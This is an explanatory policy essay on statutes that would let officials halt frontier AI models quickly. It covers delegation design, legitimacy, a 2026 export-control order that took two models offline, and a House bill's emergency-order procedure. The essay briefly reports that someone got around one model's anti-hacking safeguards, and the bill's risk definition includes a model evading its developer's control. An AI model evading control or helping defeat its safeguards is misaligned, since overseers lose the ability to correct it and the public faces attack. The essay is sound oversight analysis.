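# Laws that authorize fast government decisions about frontier AI in advance

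## What it means to authorize a decision in advance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and laws often define the term by the amount of computation used in training. Within a week, a developer can release such a model and a government can judge it dangerous and force it offline. A legislature usually needs months or years to pass a law, so some lawmakers and AI companies propose passing one in advance. The statute would name the official who may halt or permit a model, state when the official may do so, and limit that power. The official would then apply the statute when a case arose. This raises a question of democratic legitimacy, because legislators would approve a type of decision, perhaps years ahead, without ever voting on the particular model that an official later takes away from its users.

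### The mismatch in speed

The US company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a Tuesday in June 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Three days later, at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, it received a government directive that led it to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

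Legislation takes longer. In the European Union's 2019–2024 parliamentary term, laws that the Parliament and the Council of member states agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). These averages exclude bills that stalled. A typical figure would mean little for the United States, where the path of a bill is "rarely predictable" (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025) and many bills do not follow the usual sequence of stages. Members of the House introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create a power to halt frontier models, about six weeks after the June directive. It was still in committee in September.

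Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. Such laws would bind his company, and the forecast is contestable, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that models change faster than statutes do. Amodei also concedes that legislatures are often slow for good reason, since governments hold grave powers and should not usually use them in haste. Passing a statute in advance is meant to preserve that slow deliberation by moving it earlier, though legislators must then deliberate without the facts of the case.

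### The five parts of a pre-authorization

A pre-authorization is a statute that permits or requires an official to make a stated kind of decision once stated conditions hold. It is a form of delegation, in which a legislature grants decision-making power to the executive or an agency. Its drafters have to settle who decides, on what trigger, with what measures, for how long and under whose review.

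For example, the US *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as later amended, lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". Only the secretary or an acting secretary may make this decision, and neither may delegate it. The imminent hazard is the trigger, meaning the condition that must hold before anyone may use the power. The measure is the suspension, which makes it unlawful to ship the drug. The clause sets no time limit on the suspension, but it gives the manufacturer a right to prompt notice and an expedited hearing. The secretary's own department holds the hearing, so anyone who wants an outside check has to go to court.

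In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned the secretary to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug, as an imminent hazard. The secretary issued the suspension, and opponents asked a federal court to block it. According to the court's *Memorandum and Order*, they argued that the suspension was outside the secretary's authority, was arbitrary and capricious, and violated their right to due process. Congress had decided long before who could suspend a drug and on what grounds, but that did not prevent a dispute about whether the evidence on phenformin met those grounds.

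Disputes of that sort depend on the finding, an official's formal, reasoned determination that the trigger has been met. Every order to withdraw or suspend a drug approval under the clause must state the findings behind it. Without a written finding, a judge or legislator has nothing to compare with the words of the statute, and cannot easily tell a use of the delegated power from a decision the official would have taken anyway. Emergency orders on AI need written findings for the same reason. An emergency order here is a binding order, effective at once, that suspends or restricts the development, release or use of a model.

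### Licensing, powers to halt and mandated halts

Statutes of this kind follow three designs, all of which appear in the drug Act. The designs differ in what happens while the official does nothing.

Under licensing, an activity is illegal until the government approves it. In the United States, for example, no company may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. The US Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives the government 180 days from the filing of an application to either approve it or offer the applicant a hearing, unless the two sides agree on a longer period. Because the product stays off the market in the meantime, a government that licensed frontier models could stop a dangerous one without acting quickly, but slow decisions would also hold back safe models.

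Under a power to halt, by contrast, an activity is lawful until an official stops it. For example, the secretary may suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but may also consider the hazard and decide not to. If the secretary delays, the drug stays in use.

A mandated halt leaves the official no such choice after finding that the trigger is met. For example, if the secretary finds, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that experience or tests show a drug to be unsafe, the secretary *shall* withdraw its approval. "Shall" usually connotes a requirement and "may" implies discretion, as the US Supreme Court observed in *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016). Congress sometimes uses both in a single sentence, to require withdrawal in some cases and leave it to the official's judgment in others. The US Code's *Authority to withdraw approval of abbreviated drug applications*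 does this for drugs approved by the abbreviated route, which generic manufacturers use. The secretary shall withdraw an approval obtained through bribery or fraud, and may withdraw one from a company that has repeatedly proved unable to make the drug to specification and has tried to sell the result.

Under a mandated halt, somebody still has to find that the triggering event has occurred, even though the legislature has already decided what must follow. This weakens the case for seeing it as the most democratic of the designs. A provision in US foreign aid law, Section 7008, bars several kinds of aid to a government after a military coup against a duly elected leader. When the Egyptian military deposed an elected president in 2013, the State Department issued no determination on whether a coup had occurred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in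 U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). In 2009, after soldiers arrested and exiled the president of Honduras, the department called the event a coup d'état but not a "military coup", the phrase then used in the provision's title. It did suspend aid to Honduras, but in a way that let it restart some programs at its discretion. Congress later changed the title and added a waiver, which the executive first used in 2024, for Gabon.

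As of September 2025, the provision was in force against six countries, including Niger and Burma. But it sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has taken place, so officials who dislike the mandatory consequence can avoid it by never making that decision. When a legislature removes officials' discretion over a measure, they tend to regain it in deciding whether the conditions for the measure have been met. A law mandating a halt for AI models would need to specify how soon an official must rule on the evidence and what happens if no ruling comes.

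The drug Act requires the government to withdraw an unsafe drug, but only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It also lets the government act with immediate effect, but doesn't require it to. An AI law that required an immediate halt would go further than either provision.

### How much the legislature decides for itself

The wording of the trigger matters as much as the verb. Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit, attaches a fixed legal result to one or more triggering facts (Korobkin 2000, *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*). A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the answer to later judgment. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard.

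"Imminent hazard" is a standard, so applying it takes judgment. The legislative proposal that Amodei outlines has both a rule and a standard. The rule is a threshold of computing power that would determine which models must undergo testing by a qualified third party, and anyone with the figures can apply it. The government could then block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. This is a standard because somebody has to judge which risks are unacceptable.

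Each form has a drawback. A number that legislators fix in advance will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and the error grows as the technology becomes less like what they had in mind. Amodei gives a version of this worry as the reason Anthropic held back from asking for binding safety rules in 2023 and 2024. He says the shape of the risks was unclear, and a law written then could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. A standard adapts better, but it lets the official decide, after the vote, what the law requires in each case. When the legislature fixes more in advance, it makes more of the later decision itself, but that decision is more likely to fit the facts badly. In US constitutional law, the nondelegation doctrine limits how much Congress may leave open by barring it from giving away its power to make law.

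Time limits partly address this problem. A sunset is a date on which a power or an order ends unless someone renews it. To renew an order, the official must justify the halt again with fresh evidence, while renewing the power itself is up to the legislature, which can consider how officials have used it. The coup provision works much like a power with a sunset, because Congress has to include it again in each year's spending legislation. The drug secretary's suspension power has no expiry date in its text.

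### Legality, legitimacy and acceptance

An order to halt a model can be lawful but not legitimate, and people may accept an order that is neither. Fallon (2020), in *Author's Response*, a reply to commentators on a book about the US Supreme Court, separates three senses of "legitimacy". Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria, namely whether the official had the power and used it as the law prescribes. Moral legitimacy is the capacity of an institution or a decision to alter people's moral rights and obligations. A decision that has it deserves respect, and typically obedience, even from those who think it mistaken. A regime has sociological legitimacy insofar as people think it deserves respect, whether or not they are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) likewise distinguishes a normative concept from a descriptive one, and traces an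 influential version of the descriptive concept to the sociologist Max Weber. The two can be called normative legitimacy and perceived legitimacy.

An action or a government can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. Fallon's example is the Nazi regime, which may have had considerable perceived legitimacy in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy. In a less extreme case, an official who suspends one company's model to please a competitor might still meet every formal requirement of a loosely drafted statute. Conversely, if an official with no statutory power ordered a halt to a model that was about to help someone kill thousands of people, some would hold that everyone ought to obey, but a court could still strike the order down. In June 2026 Anthropic described the directive it had received as legal and complied with it, but objected that the action fell short of a "statutory process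 that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A decision can also be legitimate without being right, which matters when officials must decide within hours, since some of their decisions will be wrong. A mistaken halt can still bind people if the official reached it in the proper way. Whether a well-judged halt can lack legitimacy is more contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls held that political institutions may be legitimate but unjust, but that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. Philip Pettit disagrees, arguing that a state that imposes a just order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate. Both write about institutions rather than single orders, but if Pettit's view extends to single orders, an official's authority matters even when the halt was wise.

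Fallon lists the sources of moral legitimacy as political democracy, substantive justice and procedural fairness. A statute that an elected legislature has debated and passed in advance has a direct claim to democratic legitimacy. An order under that statute has only an indirect claim, because it comes from an official whom voters may never have chosen. Any legitimacy the order earns on its own has to come from the other two sources, through the quality of the judgment and through procedures such as stated reasons and a hearing. How much of the statute's democratic authority passes to the order is disputed.

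### What different kinds of evidence can show

That dispute is only partly factual, so no single kind of evidence can resolve it. The text of a statute or bill establishes who would hold which power, what would trigger it and how long it would last. But the text is a poor guide to how officials will use the power, as the Egyptian case shows. The June 2026 directive is better evidence of how officials behave, because they were acting under real time pressure. But it is only one case, and the government used an export control directive rather than a statute written for halting AI models. Nobody can observe how the same week would have gone under such a statute.

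Court rulings settle whether a delegation is legal in one country, for the time being. A delegation that a judge upholds as constitutional can still be a bad way for a democracy to decide. Political philosophers address that problem directly. They can work out what people who consent to a type of decision are committed to when a particular decision arises, though not whether officials keep within the terms.

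Formal models of delegation treat the legislature and the official as players with their own aims and information, and show when the legislature does better by leaving the official discretion than by fixing a rule. These results depend on the models' assumptions, and citizens may not have reason to accept an arrangement that serves the legislature's aims. The history of comparable powers, such as those over aircraft, over banks or in declared emergencies, provides evidence about what the models assume, including how often officials act too late or too readily and whether they give the power back. How far this evidence applies to frontier AI is an open question, because it depends on how closely AI models resemble aircraft and the other cases.

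Surveys and experiments measure only perceived legitimacy. They can show whether people accept a halt more readily when a legislature has approved the power beforehand, which matters for compliance and for whether the statute survives the next election. Even a large majority in favor would not establish that the order rightly binds the minority.

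## The 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026, officials used export law to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they had no statute on halting AI models. The models were offline within hours, but the government never published the standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

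Earlier that spring Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. The Trump administration began to consider a review system that would give it first access to such models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a statute that would let the president impose such a system and found no good fit. They considered the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies for national defense, which lets officials gather information from industry, but mainly to find weak points in supply chains. They recommended voluntary testing, which needed no new law.

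The president took a similar route on June 2, when he signed an executive order after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies and is not a statute. This one invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contrasts that clause with what followed.

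The disclaimer only ruled out interpreting that section of the order as authorizing licensing. It did not affect the powers that agencies already held under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it was turned off, according to Maldonado's *Congress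 Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, can use one to tell a particular company confidentially that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to China. Those letters concerned specific counterparties, and public restrictions often followed. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in covering every foreign national. Because the models were already in use, its license requirement worked as an emergency order.

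Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to people from all countries, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military use some factual basis, but they called a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

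The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description fairly well. But an export license is relevant only if the company is exporting something, and it is not clear that Anthropic was.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

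Fable 5 users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but they never receive the model's source code or its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

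Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, and infers that BIS does not yet have it. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, since legislators sometimes propose a bill only to settle doubt about existing law.

The government would probably reply that access to the models could leak some of what the weights contain through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might count as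 technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would solve the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models and did not name any such item.

Congress had therefore authorized control in advance, but only over technology going to foreigners. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off any American citizens. Americans lost Fable 5 because the company could not tell them apart from other users. This was the order's largest domestic effect, and no official had formally found it necessary.

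### A settlement without a ruling

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after two and a half weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with new safeguards that limited what it would do, while Mythos 5 went back to roughly 100 vetted US institutions. Maldonado observes that the two sides settled through private letters and did not publish what had triggered the action or what had satisfied the government.

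One customer, a legal technology company called Legion LegalTech that has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Legion dropped the case after access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The judge therefore never decided whether access is an export. A halt of less than three weeks can easily end before a court rules on the merits, and officials can then issue another on the same legal theory.

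### Rival accounts of the evidence

The order followed reports that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not detail the national security concern. It reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order and concluded that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. The White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic considered the flaw minor and saw little to fix. Anthropic had a commercial interest in downplaying the flaw, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

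In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, S&P Global (2026) reported, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for this kind of assessment.

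Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. The government could therefore impose a worldwide restriction with fewer formal checks than it applies to a single license application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be scrutinizing the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

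### The case for acting fast

The argument for speed does not depend on who was right about this flaw. Before the order, Ball and Frazier wrote that AI developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the small businesses and local governments that have to defend themselves against it. If a safeguard fails after release, attackers can use the model while officials deliberate. If officials wait for proof of harm, an attack may succeed before they act.

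Officials also had few other tools. Just Security's analysis concluded that unless the administration was willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no option except private, one-off directives. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that severely criticized the order, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

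Maldonado argues that the government could have disclosed the flaw to Anthropic in confidence, given the company a fixed period to repair it, and restricted access only if the repair failed. Maldonado cites the settlement, which limited Mythos 5 to vetted institutions, as proof that narrower remedies existed. The settlement is good evidence that such an arrangement was possible by the end of June, but weaker evidence that it was possible on the evening of June 12, because the parties needed more than two weeks to agree on the terms. Maldonado's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that taking Fable 5 offline made nobody safer if other available models could do the same things, as Anthropic maintained.

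### The charge of de facto licensing

On June 26 OpenAI, Anthropic's main US rival, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the steps together amounted to a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only, although no single step created one. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary sharing that the June 2 order had called for, but declined to make it public.

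The libertarian Cato Institute published much the same charge. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and possibly worse than an open one. Londoño considers drug approval a deeply flawed model for AI, but notes that an agency running such a process must give public reasons, hear appeals and stay within the authority Congress has delegated. A company that negotiates privately with the White House has none of these protections.

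OpenAI was not formally under a licensing rule, because it agreed to a request and called the limited release a "short-term step". Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that the request carried a threat. When a member of Congress asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

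The Fable case gives less support to Londoño's claim that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the tests. Anthropic says it had taken part in testing with the government, and the order came anyway. This suggests a different problem, that a company could cooperate and still not know whether it would be allowed to keep its model on the market.

Both think tanks want Congress to act. Londoño asks for a process that has clear parameters and covers only significant risks. The Center for American Progress says Congress may need to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

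### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government was already in court with Anthropic over a different use of its powers. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 that afternoon, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a vendor from its contracts on security grounds.

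Unlike the June letter, this action used statutes that Congress had written to exclude risky suppliers. Hegseth relied on two, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

Anthropic won in California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a process it was owed beforehand, and violated § 3252. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. They had also dropped their main argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the military installed them. The judge saw no urgency to excuse skipping the required process.

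In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under § 4713, reasoning that it should not lightly override military judgments during an active conflict. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's agenda, had filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for stretching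 the idea of a supply chain risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely. No ruling had appeared by early December.

The two decisions can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges differed sharply on how far to question a claim of urgency. The California judge could compare Hegseth's action with a statutory definition and a list of required steps, and found that it met neither. In Washington, a statute with a similar purpose did not restrain him. Judges could divide in the same way over an AI statute, even one with a carefully drafted trigger.

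### What one case can show

The June order shows that a government can act quickly without an AI statute, since Commerce acted within three days of the models' release. A new statute would therefore help less by adding speed than by providing what this order lacked, such as a public trigger, written findings and a way to have an order reviewed while it is still in force. A new statute might not replace the older powers unless Congress says so, which is why the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause matters.

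The models also went offline quickly because Anthropic ran them on a hosted service and complied the same day. Nobody could recall a model whose weights the public had already downloaded.

The reasons the process went as it did are much harder to establish. The administration that issued the order was fighting Anthropic in two courts, and some observers suspected that it had singled the company out. The secrecy could have come from that hostility, from usual practice in export control, or from the lack of a suitable law, and one episode is not enough to separate these causes. No one knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, and the public record contains no evidence that the order prevented a serious attack.

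## Two bills that would let the US government halt a model

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give a cabinet secretary express power to halt a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department sent the June letter, and would let the Secretary act before any harm occurs. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could use it only after something has gone wrong. Neither bill has become law.

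The FRONTIER Act turns one part of a much larger proposal into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that proposal in early June as a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft covered subjects from workforce development to international standards, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, and it would have overridden state rules on frontier AI for three years. Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns routine supervision, such as published safety plans, incident reports and government-licensed private auditors. The power to halt a model is in section 8.

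### The trigger in section 8

Under section 8, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order to halt a frontier model on finding that its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section does not require the Secretary to issue an order, even after such a finding.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Lawful federal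 government activity does not count.

The bill sets casualty and damage figures as rules, but it leaves "foreseeable" and "material" as standards and gives no probability for either. Two officials could agree that an attack would injure 60 people but disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of that attack was material.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm, so only the chance has to be present or impending, and the harm itself could come much later. Read literally, the trigger would cover a model that exists today and might help someone kill people in two years. A court might well give "imminent" its ordinary, narrower meaning, but Congress could remove the doubt by stating how soon the harm must be expected.

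The definition would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 either. Anthropic mainly objected in June that other public models could do the same things. A developer making that objection under section 8 could cite the weapons clause, which covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". The Secretary could reply that a separate exclusion, for publicly accessible information, counts only sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a model is not excused because another public model offers the same assistance.

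The Secretary would have more discretion over what an order requires than over when one can be issued. An order could cover all or part of a model's development or use. It could apply only to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or only while specified safeguards are missing. The first order could therefore have imposed the limits that the June settlement placed on Mythos 5. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights and works alone.

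### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. This resembles the sequence that Maldonado thought the government should have followed in June, though the bill sets no minimum time for the fix. The Secretary can skip these steps by determining in writing that the risk is too imminent to allow them, but must then, promptly after serving the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

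The order takes effect when it is served. It must state its preliminary basis, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any corrective action that could remove the risk. If Commerce had acted under section 8 in June, Anthropic would have received much of what it complained was missing from the letter.

A final order requires the Secretary to make the full finding and to state its factual basis and the principal reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the statement must include a technical assessment that applies them. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and a Secretary who has published none can make the finding without an assessment.

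The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the post. The same line lets the Secretary fill it. The Secretary would therefore choose the main adviser on an order, and can also choose the officer who conducts the hearing on it.

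For the largest developers, the evidence might come from a licensed auditor. A company with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to retain one. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Section 8 sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond.

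### A calendar for one order

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and both sides use all the time the bill allows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
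| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order |
| 55 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225 | A first renewal of the full 90 days lapses, unless the Secretary renews again |

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. After the decision, a provisional order can last only seven more days. In this example, that would be day 47, so the 45-day limit comes first.

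No court may review the merits until the Secretary issues a final order, which in this calendar happens between day 40 and day 45. A developer can bring that date forward by requesting a hearing on day 1. The Secretary must then decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38 unless a final order replaces it. A developer that requests no hearing might reach court even sooner, because the Secretary may issue a final order once the ten days have passed, but the Secretary could also wait until day 45.

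The halt ends on day 45 if the Secretary has received a request for a hearing and has not decided on it, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order without that decision. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

The developer can challenge a final order by suing in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The court must expedite the case but has no deadline for ruling.

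If the Secretary withdraws a provisional order or lets it lapse, no final order follows and no court reviews the merits. The June halt lasted less than three weeks, and under section 8 it could have begun and ended without a ruling. If the Secretary had taken the full 30 days to decide on a hearing, the halt might also have ended before Anthropic had that decision. The bill improves on the June procedure by entitling the developer to written reasons and, in a hearing, to the evidence. It does much less to help the developer get an early decision from someone outside the Commerce Department.

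Constitutional claims are an exception. From day 0, a developer could ask a court to rule that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The developer could argue, for example, that Congress had delegated too much power, though the argument's success would depend on the case law on delegation. It is less clear whether the exception covers abuses of a valid power. A claim that a provisional order was retaliation, like the one Anthropic won on in California, would concern the Secretary's motives and not the statute, so a developer might have to wait for a final order to bring it.

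### Renewal without a vote

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts, and the developer can challenge it in court. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a model could stay offline for years if the Secretary kept finding that the risk persisted and the courts kept finding the reasons adequate.

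The main safeguard against this is that the Secretary must rescind the order once its stated conditions are met, and must rescind any part of it that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. The second duty matters because section 8 doesn't expressly require the Secretary to choose the narrowest measure at the start. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, but that answer comes from the Secretary who issued the order.

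Congress receives a copy of every order and renewal within three days, notice within seven days of an order ending, and a report at least twice a year. It does not vote at any point, so a majority that thought a halt mistaken would have to pass a new law to end it, probably over the president's veto. The Center for American Progress had suggested that Congress might keep a power to override such restrictions, but section 8 does not include one. The power to order a halt also has no sunset.

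Requiring Congress to vote on the first order would defeat the purpose of acting quickly. That objection is much weaker by day 135, when the government has had more than four months to assemble its evidence. A bill could let the Secretary issue the first final order alone and require Congress to approve any renewal. A divided Congress might then let a justified halt expire by failing to act, but legislators would have a say on the particular model.

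The public would know less than Congress. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but could redact them for reasons such as trade secrets and national security. The Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders.

### Closing off the other routes

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8.

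However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the action, and officials choose which reason to state. The June letter cited the risk of foreign military use and rules on emerging technology. Section 8 would have blocked the letter only if imminent catastrophic risk was the reason "in whole or in substantial part", and the letter included too little detail about the government's concern for a court to easily tell whether this was the case. The clause would also not affect actions taken for unrelated reasons, such as the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

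It might cover informal pressure, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. But the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, and a request is already unenforceable, so the remedy would have been of little use to OpenAI when it agreed to a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

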